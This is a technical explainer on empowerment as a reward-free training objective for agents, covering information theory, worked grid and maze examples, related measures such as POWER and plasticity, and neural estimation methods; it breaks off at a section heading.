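# Empowerment as an Intrinsic Objective for Training Agents Across Many Starting Contexts

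## Agents, channels and information: the concepts needed

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent can influence what it will later observe. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) describe an agent, minimally, as something that is influenced by past observations and acts to influence future ones. Walking robots and programs that play video games are both agents in this sense. Such agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a designer supplies a reward, a number scoring each moment of behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the agent by trial and error to increase the total. Empowerment requires no reward from a designer. It depends on what the agent can do, what it can sense and how the environment connects the two, so it can serve as a training objective before anyone has chosen a task.

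The first argument for training this way is that rewards take work to write. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who proposed the measure in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), objected that designers have to construct and adjust a separate utility function for every system and task. A reward also covers only the task it describes, and much of what makes a situation good or bad has little to do with any one task. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani use the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without working out how the rest of their lives would go with and without it. Salge and colleagues' explanation is that people value being prepared. Researchers who train agents hope for a similar benefit. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), Keller, Kutscher and colleagues value reward-free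 experience to the extent that it builds a model of the world that later supports new tasks with little or no practice on them.

### The loop of observing and acting

At each time step t, the environment is in a state s_t, a full description of everything in it that affects what happens next. The agent receives an observation o_t, which may leave out much of the state, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles. It takes an action a_t, the environment moves to a new state with probability p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action given what the agent observes. It is written π(a | o), or π(a | s) when the agent observes the state itself.

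If we add a reward and the agent can see the state, this is the standard Markov decision process of reinforcement learning. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, omit the reward and call the result a controlled Markov process. When the agent cannot see the state, theorists often add an assumption to keep the problem manageable. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025), in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, assume that the current observation and action predict the next observation as well as the entire history would, so the agent needs no memory.

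Any statement about influence also needs a horizon, which is how far ahead to look for the effects of an action. The simplest choice is a fixed number of steps n, but the horizon can also be set by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later effects geometrically less weight. With γ = 0.99, the weighted average distance ahead is 100 steps.

Klyubin and colleagues' central idea was to treat this loop as communication over a channel. The agent's actions are the message sent, its sensor reading some steps later is the message received, and the environment is the channel. The agent's control can then be measured by how much information the channel can carry, a quantity defined in information theory since the 1940s.

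### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) gives the example of a teletype with 32 symbols, each of which represents 5 bits. Because the measure is logarithmic, two punched cards hold twice as much information as one, although the number of possible patterns is squared. Uneven odds lower the entropy, so a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

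Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after one sees Y. Suppose an agent on an open grid picks one of four directions at random and then senses its exact position. Before the reading, an onlooker has 2 bits of uncertainty about the choice, and afterwards none, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If walls on all sides keep the agent where it is, the reading reveals nothing and the figure is zero, however many actions the agent has. The quantity is symmetric, so one can also compute it as H(Y) − H(Y|X). Its conditional version, I(X;Y|Z), is the same quantity worked out separately for each value of a third variable Z and then averaged.

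The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

It gives the average extra surprise, in bits, for someone who expects q when the truth is p. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Someone who expects a fair coin and gets the nine-in-ten coin incurs 0.53 bits of extra surprise per toss. Someone who expects the biased coin and gets the fair one incurs 0.74 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Its link to mutual information matters a good deal for what follows:

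I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) D(p(y|x)‖p(y)).

When X is the action and Y is the outcome, the formula gives the average divergence between the distribution of outcomes under each action and the distribution pooled across all actions. Actions carry more information the more their outcomes differ from the pooled outcomes.

A channel is the table of probabilities p(y|x) that connects inputs to outputs. Mutual information depends on the channel and also on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity removes the dependence on the sender by taking the best case:

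C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

If an agent has four noiseless actions with four different results, the channel's capacity is 2 bits, which the agent attains by using each action equally often. If two of the four actions lead to the same result, using each action equally often yields only 1.5 bits. The agent can get log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, by treating the two duplicates as one option and using each of the three distinct options a third of the time. Tse (2017) shows in *Lecture 9* that capacity cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of inputs or of the number of outputs. An agent with a thousand actions and a one-bit sensor therefore has at most one bit of control over a single reading.

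Noise lowers the figure further. The standard example is the binary symmetric channel, which flips each bit with a fixed probability. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* introduces it as a faulty disk drive. The channel treats 0 and 1 alike, so the best input uses both equally often, which gives the output an entropy of 1 bit. If the flip probability is 10%, the output still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty once the input is known. The capacity is therefore 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. This matches the general formula 1 − H₂(p) in TU Berlin's *Channel Capacity*, where H₂(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Flipping 10% of the bits removes nearly half the capacity because the receiver can't tell which bits were flipped.

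Klyubin and colleagues also point out that capacity measures influence, while mutual information does not. Capacity assumes a sender who can set X at will. Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot separate cause from correlation. For example, a barometer shares information with the weather without controlling it.

### What mixing does to information

Mutual information is concave in the input distribution and convex in the channel. For a fixed channel, a mixture of two input distributions gives at least the average of the mutual information each gives separately. For a fixed input distribution, a mixture of two channels gives at most the average. Both proofs in *Convexity and related notions*, a set of MIT lecture notes, introduce a random variable Z that selects which of the two input distributions or channels is used.

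For concavity, let Z select the input distribution. The output depends on Z only through the input X, and expanding the information that X and Z jointly give about Y in two different orders leads to

I(X;Y) = I(X;Y|Z) + I(Z;Y).

The term I(X;Y|Z) is the average of the information sent under the two input distributions, and I(Z;Y) cannot be negative, so their mixture sends at least as much as that average. In the grid world, an agent that moves only up or down sends 1 bit, as does one that moves only left or right. An even mixture of the two habits sends 2 bits, and the additional bit is information about which habit was in use. Concavity also means that any local maximum over input distributions is the global maximum. For channels with a modest number of inputs and outputs, an iterative algorithm due to Blahut finds it.

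For convexity, let Z select the channel, independently of the input. The same kind of expansion now gives

I(X;Y) = I(X;Y|Z) − I(X;Z|Y).

The subtracted term is the information that the channel's identity would add about the input for someone who has already seen the output. For example, suppose two rooms each have two buttons and a lamp. In one room the left button turns the lamp on and the right button turns it off, and in the other the wiring is reversed. Within either room, the buttons carry 1 bit to the lamp. Someone who is equally likely to be in either room, and doesn't know which, sees the lamp lit half the time whichever button is pressed, so the blurred channel carries no information. If both rooms had the same wiring, blurring would lose nothing. Because the subtracted term is never negative, blurring several channels together never raises mutual information above their average,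 and it lowers it whenever knowing the channel would have helped to interpret the output. This holds for every input distribution, so the capacity of a blurred channel cannot exceed the average of the separate capacities.

### Skills, encoders and contexts

The input to an agent's channel can be a single action, a fixed sequence of actions that the agent carries out regardless of what it observes, or a skill, which is a way of behaving that reacts to what the agent observes along the way. Each skill has a code z. A skill-conditioned policy π(a | s, z) takes this code as an input along with the current state, so one neural network can represent many skills. One code might make a simulated robot walk to the north wall, stepping around obstacles, and another might make it push a box into a corner. Levy and colleagues draw each coordinate of z uniformly between −1 and 1, which gives a continuum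 of possible codes. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes this line of work as empowerment applied to entire policies instead of individual actions.

The outcome is the later state or observation used to measure a skill's effect. Mutual information between z and the outcome measures how many skills lead to distinguishable outcomes, so 3 bits correspond to eight skills that an observer could tell apart without error. In practice, a second network, the decoder, identifies the skill from the outcome during training. When skills replace actions, training the skill-conditioned policy changes the channel itself. Mutual information is convex in the channel, so a local maximum is no longer guaranteed to be global.

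An encoder is a network that turns an observation into a representation, usually a much shorter list of numbers, which the policy receives in place of the raw observation. Some information about the state may be lost in this step, and none can be added. When an encoder gives two different observations the same representation, which is called aliasing, the agent has to treat the two situations the same way, like the person who does not know which room the buttons are in.

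Here, "context" means the situation from which we measure control. Klyubin and colleagues mention it in a footnote, as a compact representation of the channel's condition when the agent acts. For Ji and colleagues it is the state in which a skill starts, and for Levy and colleagues it is the encoder's representation of the first observation. It can also be a setting of the environment, such as the layout of a maze. Ji and colleagues stress that the context is distinct from the current state. If a robot begins a skill in a doorway and moves down a corridor, its current state changes with every step, but the doorway remains the context until the skill ends.

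### Intrinsic objectives and the contrast with curiosity

An objective is intrinsic when its value comes from the agent's own actions, observations and learned models, not from success at an outside task. Keller and colleagues sort such objectives into three families. Curiosity objectives reward prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress in the agent's model of the world. Entropy objectives reward visits to rarely sampled regions. Competency objectives, which include empowerment, reward a reliable connection between the agent's choices and their results. The families partly overlap, but they reward different quantities. A typical novelty reward, the one in *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), is minus the logarithm of a state's share of all visits so far, so it fades as the state becomes familiar. Empowerment has no such term, so a state that offers many options does not lose value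 through repeated visits.

This makes empowerment, by design, a poor objective for exploration. Salge and colleagues call it a complement to curiosity, since an agent that already has high empowerment has no incentive under this measure to explore further, even if it knows little else about its environment. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) observes that novelty and surprise both draw an agent towards noise, because a noisy region never runs out of unfamiliar observations. Empowerment avoids this well-known problem because a screen of random static that the agent's actions can't affect adds no empowerment.

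Empowerment can favour a noisy option when the agent controls part of what it observes. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine whose alarm may ring once, at an unpredictable time, or never. At startup the agent must choose permanently between an inspection mode, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves a display switched off, and a play mode, in which the display shows a digit and a randomly coloured background in response to each button press. Inspection is more informative, because no finite period of silence can settle whether the alarm will ring. A count-based novelty reward leads the agent to choose play mode over any scoring period of 64 steps or more, because the display offers more variety. A surprise reward also leads it to choose play mode, because the colours stay unpredictable.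 An agent that maximises empowerment chooses play mode because its buttons determine the digit, which gives it one bit of control whenever the display is due to respond.

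## What empowerment measures

As Klyubin and colleagues defined it in 2005, n-step empowerment is the capacity of the channel from n actions to a single later sensor reading. Starting at time t, the agent performs the actions A = (A_t, …, A_{t+n−1}) in a row and then reads its sensor, which gives S_{t+n}. The empowerment of the starting situation is

E_n = max over p(a) of I(A; S_{t+n}),

where p(a) is a probability distribution over whole action sequences. The result describes what the agent could do from that situation, whatever it goes on to do.

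Agents normally act on what they sense, so their actions may be correlated with later sensor readings without influencing them. *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005), a companion paper by the same three researchers, rules this out by imagining an agent with "free will" that chooses its sequence of actions without regard to the state of the world. Any information about that choice in later sensor readings must then have come through the actions.

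### A worked example on a grid

Consider an agent on a grid that can step in any of four directions or stay where it is, and that senses its exact position. If it walks into a wall, it stays put. Nothing is random, so the action sequence determines the sensor reading and H(S|A) is zero. Salge and colleagues show that empowerment then reduces to the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce. On a large grid with no other obstacles, the values are as follows.

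| Steps | Open cell | Cell against one wall | Corner cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 4 cells, 2.00 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |
| 5 | 61 cells, 5.93 bits | 36 cells, 5.17 bits | 21 cells, 4.39 bits |

In the corner, two of the five actions run into walls and have the same effect as staying put, so only three outcomes are possible. From the open cell, there are 25 two-step sequences but only 13 destinations, because some sequences end in the same cell, such as north then east and east then north. An agent that used all 25 sequences equally often would return to its starting cell a fifth of the time and send 3.54 bits. To reach the full 3.70 bits, it has to choose sequences so that it ends in each of the 13 cells equally often.

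Now suppose the floor is slippery. On a fraction of moves the agent's choice has no effect, and it lands at random on one of the five cells within one step, including the one it was aiming for. If the agent starts in an open cell and slips on 20% of its moves, knowing its action still leaves 0.95 bits of uncertainty about where it lands. One-step empowerment falls to 2.32 − 0.95 = 1.37 bits, less than the agent would have in a corner with a dry floor. If it slips on half of its moves, empowerment is 0.55 bits, and if it slips on every move, empowerment is zero. In that last case the agent is still equally likely to land on any of the five cells, but its actions have no influence on which one.

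### The box and the maze

Klyubin and colleagues first tried the measure on an unbounded grid of this kind, with a box in one cell, and computed five-step empowerment for each starting position. An immovable box blocked some routes and lowered empowerment nearby from 5.93 bits (61 reachable cells) to as little as 5.86 bits (58 cells). When the agent could push the box, empowerment near it rose to as much as 7.79 bits (about 221 outcomes), because each distinguishable combination of agent position and box position counted as a separate outcome.

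They then removed the box from the agent's sensor. With the immovable box, empowerment stayed the same, because the box's position never varied and the agent could still detect the blocked routes. With the pushable box, empowerment became 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. The agent could still move the box but could not sense the change, and influence that never reaches the sensor adds nothing to empowerment.

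The second experiment used a maze of 10 by 10 cells. One-step empowerment ranged from 1 bit in dead ends to 2.32 bits in cells with no adjacent walls. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and from the best cell the agent could reach 85 of the 100 cells. It was generally highest where the average walking distance to the rest of the maze was shortest. Both experiments were deterministic, so measuring empowerment amounted to counting reachable readings, and the count was high in central places, as expected. The researchers argued that empowerment would adapt where a distance map would not. If a predator entered the maze, and all actions were defined to have the same effect once the agent was dead, empowerment would be zero after death and lower in places where the agent risked being caught, while the distances between cells would stay the same.

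### Choices that change the number

An agent's empowerment is defined only once we specify a horizon, a set of outcomes, and what the agent may do between its first action and the final measurement.

Empowerment depends on the horizon, the number of steps the agent looks ahead. With a horizon of one step, only adjacent walls affect a cell's score. With a horizon long enough to cross the whole maze, the agent can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the measure can't rank them. Useful horizons lie in between, but the definition gives no rule for choosing one. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) object to this arbitrariness in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and give an example in which a state's empowerment alternates between odd and even horizons, so it has no long-run value. Long horizons also make exact computation slow, since an agent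 with five actions has nearly ten million ten-step sequences.

Whether two actions have different results depends on what counts as the outcome. The companion paper from 2005 gives the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The visible page is the same either way, but the feeling of the hand moving is different. The paper includes only what the agent itself perceives. A patient's ability to make a particular neuron fire, for example, adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if a neurosurgeon can observe the result but the patient never perceives it, even indirectly. Within that limit, the outcome can be any function of what the actions influence, including the agent's memory or the whole series of readings along the way.

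Empowerment over a whole series of readings can be much larger than empowerment over the final reading alone. Imagine two buildings in which a visitor enters one of two rooms and then leaves by one of two exits. In the first building each room has its own exit, and in the second each room opens onto both. In either building, the visitor has two possible positions after one step and two after two steps, so empowerment over the final reading is 1 bit at both horizons. Over the whole path, empowerment is 1 bit in the first building and 2 bits in the second. Turner and colleagues use a pair of environments with this property to argue that empowerment fails to capture control over the future, though they accept that counting trajectories could fix this. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) defines a generalised empowerment with separate settings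 for how long the agent acts, then waits, then observes. For its continuous systems, the paper also adds noise to the observation, which sets how finely the agent can distinguish end states.

None of these choices concerns whether an outcome is useful. In an example from the companion paper, an animal lives in complete darkness and its senses use energy. Selection for empowerment would remove its eyes. If the animal could produce a flash of light it could see, selection would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash had no other benefit.

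**Scripts or skills.** The 2005 definition uses fixed action sequences, or scripts, as the input. Control engineers call this open-loop control. In closed-loop control, the agent can react to what it observes. If the wiring of the two-button lamp is set at random after the agent commits to a script but before it presses a button, either script turns the lamp on half the time, so the choice of script provides zero bits of empowerment. An agent that can look at the wiring before choosing a button has two reliable skills, turning the lamp on and turning it off, which provide 1 bit.

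Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to require much more computation. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) presents a case where feedback matters a good deal. In its Windy Bridge example, a narrow bridge three steps long, with water on both sides, connects a cramped area to a wide open space. Wind sometimes pushes the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and an agent that lands in the water can do nothing further. Open-loop empowerment falls towards the middle of the bridge, because many fixed action sequences end in the water, and rises again only on the far side. An agent that always moves towards higher values therefore never crosses. When the calculation lets the agent correct its course, empowerment rises steadily across the bridge. The two versions agree exactly without wind, and the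 gap between them grows as the wind gets stronger.

Their closed-loop measure is the information that the actions and the intermediate observations together provide about the final state, so, as they point out, it includes some of the effect of the wind. An agent that drifts at random and whose actions do nothing would still receive a positive score, because its position halfway through helps to predict where it ends up. They accepted this drawback because they could compute this measure with an extension of Blahut's algorithm. Measuring the information that the choice of skill provides about the outcome avoids the problem, since the agent makes that choice before any wind blows.

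**When to take the reading.** Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, use skills as the input and also replace the fixed horizon with a random one. After each step the process continues with probability γ and otherwise stops, and the state at that moment, S₊, is the outcome. Its distribution under skill z from starting state s₀ is

p(s₊ = s | s₀, z) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ p(s_t = s | s₀, z),

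with the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The discount factor now sets the timescale, which answers part of the objection about arbitrary horizons. It also means that empowerment is no longer a simple count, even in a deterministic world. For example, suppose four skills walk off in four different directions and γ is 0.9. One time in ten the process stops before the agent has moved, and the reading reveals nothing about the skill. The skills therefore carry 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 bits instead of 2. A random stopping time does not help with the two buildings, though, because the outcome is still a single reading.

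### Having control and exercising it

A capacity describes the best an agent could do, and an agent may do much less. Ji and colleagues give the two quantities separate names. Effective empowerment is the information that one particular skill-conditioned policy π achieves from a starting state:

E_eff(π, s₀) = I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s₀), when the agent runs π.

Potential empowerment is the most that any such policy could achieve from the same state:

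E_pot(s₀) = max over π of E_eff(π, s₀).

Effective empowerment is computed with every skill code equally likely. This loses no generality, because a policy can give a behaviour more weight by assigning it to more codes.

They illustrate the difference between potential and effective empowerment with two hikers on a mountain. One climbs to the peak and stays there, and the other sets off down one of the many trails. Suppose there are eight trails to eight places that are easy to tell apart, and ignore the randomness of the stopping time. The peak then has a potential empowerment of 3 bits, whichever hiker is standing on it. A hiker who can follow all eight trails, and picks each equally often, also has an effective empowerment of 3 bits. One who knows only four of them has 2 bits, and one who always takes the same trail, or always stays on the peak, has none.

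Maximising potential empowerment and maximising effective empowerment lead to different behaviour. An agent that maximises potential empowerment treats E_pot as a reward for each state it visits, so it heads for states that offer many options. Ji and colleagues prove that such states are central in a precise geometric sense. An agent that maximises effective empowerment learns skills that lead to clearly different outcomes. Most current methods for learning skills without rewards maximise effective empowerment, often from a fixed starting state, although some of the papers call it simply "empowerment".

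In most of the older literature, the agent estimates at each step the empowerment of the states it could move to, then picks the action that leads to the highest. Tiomkin and colleagues stress that the agent never carries out the hypothetical action sequences used in this estimate. Their 2024 study of dynamical systems used this method to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum without any reward for doing so. A hanging pendulum tends to return to rest, so weak pushes lead to similar end states, whereas small pushes in opposite directions from the upright position lead to very different ones. The upright position therefore has higher empowerment, and the agent acts to stay there.

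Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment, so if a trained agent's skills achieve 5 bits, the state must offer at least 5. A score of 1 bit is harder to interpret, because the state may offer few options or the agent may not have learned to use the ones available.

### Entropy, power and plasticity

Several other quantities reward an agent for having a varied or open future, and they can disagree with empowerment.

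The quantity closest to empowerment is the entropy of future states. We can write empowerment as the largest achievable value of H(S) − H(S|A), and an agent that maximises entropy maximises only the first term. In a deterministic world the second term is zero, so the two objectives have the same maximum. Noise makes them differ. On the slippery floor, if an agent chooses its actions with equal probability, its next position has 2.32 bits of entropy at every slip rate, but its empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to zero as the slip rate rises.

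Turner and colleagues start from goals instead of information, and define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of them. Their measure draws a reward function R at random, finds the highest discounted total V*_R(s, γ) that any policy could collect from state s, and averages over many draws:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

They subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the value finite as γ approaches 1. They use this measure to prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open.

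A small example shows how the two measures differ. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A dead end, which the agent can never leave, has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can remain, or from which it can move next door and remain there, has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. A third state, where the agent can remain or move next door but must come straight back if it moves, has a POWER of about 0.58 when γ is close to 1. Empowerment over the final reading is zero in the dead end and 1 bit in both other states at every horizon, because from each of them the agent can be in exactly two places at the final reading, so empowerment doesn't distinguish the state that lets the agent stay next door from the one that doesn't.

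POWER also depends on an arbitrary choice, the distribution of rewards. If the only reward is for being in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. Empowerment needs no rewards, but it depends on which outcomes count and how finely the agent can sense them.

Both measures can also count abilities that an agent will never acquire. Turner and colleagues describe a state with a huge number of actions, of which one leads to a first destination, one to a second and all the rest to a third. In a neighbouring state, half the actions lead to one destination and half to another. The first state has more POWER for most distributions of rewards, and more potential empowerment (1.58 bits against 1). But an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it has more control in the second state. Turner and colleagues therefore define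 a version of POWER that counts only the policies the agent knows, much as effective empowerment counts only the skills it has.

Plasticity concerns influence in the opposite direction, from what an agent observes to what it does. Abel and colleagues measure both directions with directed information, a quantity that information theorists developed for two-way communication:

I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁, …, X_i ; Y_i | Y₁, …, Y_{i−1}).

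Directed information sums, over all steps, the information that the inputs so far provide about the next output beyond what the earlier outputs revealed. It is called empowerment when measured from actions to observations, and plasticity when measured from observations to actions. An agent that follows a fixed script has no plasticity. An agent and its environment both respond to a history of signals with a new signal, so we can swap their roles, and the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker and each observes only the other's moves, Alice's empowerment is Bob's plasticity. A larger pile of chips gives Alice more possible bets, which raises her empowerment and gives Bob more to respond to.

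Abel and colleagues prove that no agent can maximise both plasticity and empowerment over the same period. The two add up to the total information that actions and observations share, and this total cannot exceed what either stream can hold. Ten yes-or-no actions hold at most 10 bits. If all 10 go into determining what the agent observes, none are left for responding to it. Their example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end of the row, the lever has no effect and a coin toss sets the light, so the mouse has the most to learn from what it sees. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely. In the rooms between, the mouse gradually gains empowerment and loses plasticity as it moves towards the end where the lever has full control.

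The theorem sets a ceiling on the sum of plasticity and empowerment, so an agent well below the ceiling can increase both. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Hadi's account of a talk by Abel, describes two small experiments in which a learning program chose repeatedly between two slot machines. The more often the program chose at random, the less plasticity it had, and it had none when every choice was random. Its empowerment rose when it began with optimistic estimates of the machines, which led it to try both. The ceiling also applies to a single period, so an agent can mostly learn from its surroundings in one period and mostly control them in the next.

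Under this definition, every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity, because its actions already determine everything it observes. For the same reason, feedback doesn't improve control in such an environment, so scripts and reactive policies scored the same on the windless bridge. With wind, an agent has to respond to it to get across, so it needs some plasticity to keep its control.

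## How empowerment is estimated and trained with neural networks

Counting reachable cells gives an agent's empowerment only when nothing is random. With noise, we have to search for the distribution over action sequences that gives the most information about the resulting state. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm (1972).

### Exact computation and its limits

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the algorithm for a single state s. It requires the probability p(s′ | s, a) of every outcome s′ under every action sequence a.

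1. Give every action sequence the same probability p(a).
2. Pool the outcomes under the current probabilities. For each sequence, compute d(a), the KL divergence in bits between that sequence's own outcomes and the pool.
3. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the average of d(a) under p(a), which is the current estimate of empowerment, no longer changes.

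In the earlier example, the agent has four noiseless actions, two of which lead to the same place. When all four are equally likely, the shared outcome makes up half the pool, so each duplicate action has a divergence of 1 bit and each of the other two has 2 bits. Step 3 doubles the weight of the duplicates and quadruples the weight of the others. After rescaling, the probabilities are 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3, and the estimate rises from 1.5 bits to the true capacity of 1.58 bits. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that one update from equal probabilities is always enough in a deterministic world, while noisy worlds usually need more.

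Reweighting the actions can change the estimate a great deal. Jung and colleagues describe a state with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result. An agent that used them equally often would send about 0.08 bits. The algorithm gives half the probability to the one action with a different result, which raises this to the full 1 bit.

The algorithm can require too much computation. In Jung and colleagues' version, the work in each round grows with the square of the number of action sequences. Five actions over three steps make about 16,000 pairs of sequences, but over ten steps they make about 95 trillion. There can also be too many outcomes to list. For example, a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible values. The algorithm also needs the outcome probabilities, which an agent in a new environment doesn't have.

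When states are continuous, the sum over outcomes in step 2 becomes an integral, which Jung and colleagues estimated by Monte Carlo sampling. They drew random outcomes for each action sequence and averaged the logarithm of how much more likely each outcome was under that sequence than in the pool. When they did not know the dynamics, they fitted them with Gaussian process regression, which returns a prediction together with its uncertainty. They also added a little noise to deterministic simulations. Without it, almost any two action sequences would end at different points, however close together, and empowerment would be at its maximum nearly everywhere. The method still had to enumerate action sequences, and their experiments typically looked only three or five steps ahead.

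In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) considered this too slow for a robot to compute while acting. They avoided most of the sampling by assuming that outcomes follow Gaussian distributions, for which the KL divergence has an exact formula. On a simulated pendulum with known dynamics, their estimate was highest in the upright position, as it should be.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, took the Gaussian idea further with a method called Latent-GCE. It trains encoders for observations and for action sequences so that, in the encoded space, a simple equation holds approximately:

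outcome = G(s) × actions + Gaussian noise.

The matrix G(s), which another network computes from the starting state, contains the effect of every action coordinate on every outcome coordinate. Standard linear algebra splits such a channel into independent directions, each with a gain g_i that measures how strongly the agent can push the outcome that way relative to the noise. The capacity is then

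C = max ½ Σ log₂(1 + g_i p_i),

where the maximum is over ways of dividing a fixed budget of effort among the directions as p₁, p₂ and so on. This is a quick calculation, and it requires no list of action sequences. The price is the assumption that, once encoded, actions have linear effects. The inputs are also still scripts, so the method cannot credit an agent for correcting its course.

### A lower bound from a decoder

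A different approach avoids modelling the environment at all. It rests on a bound due to David Barber and Felix Agakov, which applies equally to action sequences and to skills. Suppose an agent in starting state s₀ draws a skill code z from a distribution p(z) and runs the skill, which leads to outcome s. The information that the outcome carries about the skill is

I(Z;S | s₀) = H(Z) + average of log p(z | s₀, s).

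The first term is easy to compute because the designer usually chooses the distribution of skills. The second contains the true probability that outcome s came from skill z. To compute that probability, we would need to know how likely every other skill was to lead to the same outcome.

The bound replaces it with q(z | s₀, s), the probability that a decoder network assigns to the skill after seeing the start and the outcome. Since log p = log q + log(p/q), we can rewrite the information without any approximation as

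I(Z;S | s₀) = H(Z) + average of log q(z | s₀, s) + average of D(p(z | s₀, s) ‖ q(z | s₀, s)).

The last term is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's, averaged over outcomes. A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the term leaves a lower bound:

L = H(Z) + average of log q(z | s₀, s).

The gap between L and the true information is the term we dropped. It is zero only when the decoder's probabilities are correct for every outcome that occurs.

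Suppose an agent has four equally likely skills, each of which always leads to a different place. The outcome identifies the skill with certainty, so the true information is 2 bits. If the decoder always gives the true skill a probability of 0.8, the bound is L = 2 + log₂ 0.8 = 1.68 bits. The missing 0.32 bits are the divergence between the true distribution over skills, which is certain, and the decoder's distribution, however the decoder spreads the remaining 0.2 over the other skills. This decoder's top choice is always right, so the loss comes entirely from underconfidence. A decoder that gives each skill a probability of 0.25 has a bound of zero, and one that gives the true skill only 0.1 has a bound of −1.32 bits, although the true information can't be negative.

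L is at most the effective empowerment of the current skills, so a low value may reflect a poor decoder as well as poor control. This upper limit applies to averages over fresh experience. A decoder that has memorised its training examples can score higher on them than the true information.

### The training loop

The bound turns into a training method because the policy and the decoder can both raise L. In each round, the program samples a starting context s₀ and a skill code z, runs the policy π(a | s, z) until the skill ends, and stores the outcome together with the code. It trains the decoder to predict the code from the start and the outcome, which is ordinary supervised learning. It then trains the policy by reinforcement learning with the reward

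r = log q(z | s₀, s) − log p(z).

With the four skills above, the policy receives 1.68 bits for ending in a place where the decoder gives the true skill a probability of 0.8, nothing where it gives 0.25, and −1.32 bits where it gives 0.1. The average reward is L, so training also produces a running estimate of the agent's control. Training doesn't require the environment's transition probabilities because, as Mohamed and Rezende point out, the average in L can be estimated from samples alone, which the agent gets by acting.

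*VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) describes training as a cooperative game between the policy and the decoder. Cooperation avoids much of the instability of training two networks against each other. But training the policy changes the channel, so the process, unlike Blahut–Arimoto, can settle on a mediocre set of skills.

In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) had trouble training the policy because its reward changes whenever the decoder does. Their algorithm worked with a linear function and a small number of skills but failed with neural networks. They got it to work by alternating between holding the reward fixed while the policy learned and holding the policy fixed while the reward was updated. Even then, only some runs succeeded when the skill codes were continuous.

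The other problem was exploration. Suppose one of the four skills leads the agent to a new place, which might be ideal for that skill because no other skill goes there. The decoder has not been trained on this place and may give the true skill a probability of 0.25 or less. The reward is then zero or negative, while the familiar destination still yields 1.68 bits. The policy therefore learns to avoid the new place, and the decoder never gets the examples that would have corrected it.

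Most current implementations train on stored episodes so that they need to collect fewer new ones, which introduces a further mismatch. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) makes explicit that the decoder then fits the skills as earlier versions of the policy performed them. The decoder therefore lags behind the current policy unless it also receives the policy's parameters as an input.

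### From action sequences to skills

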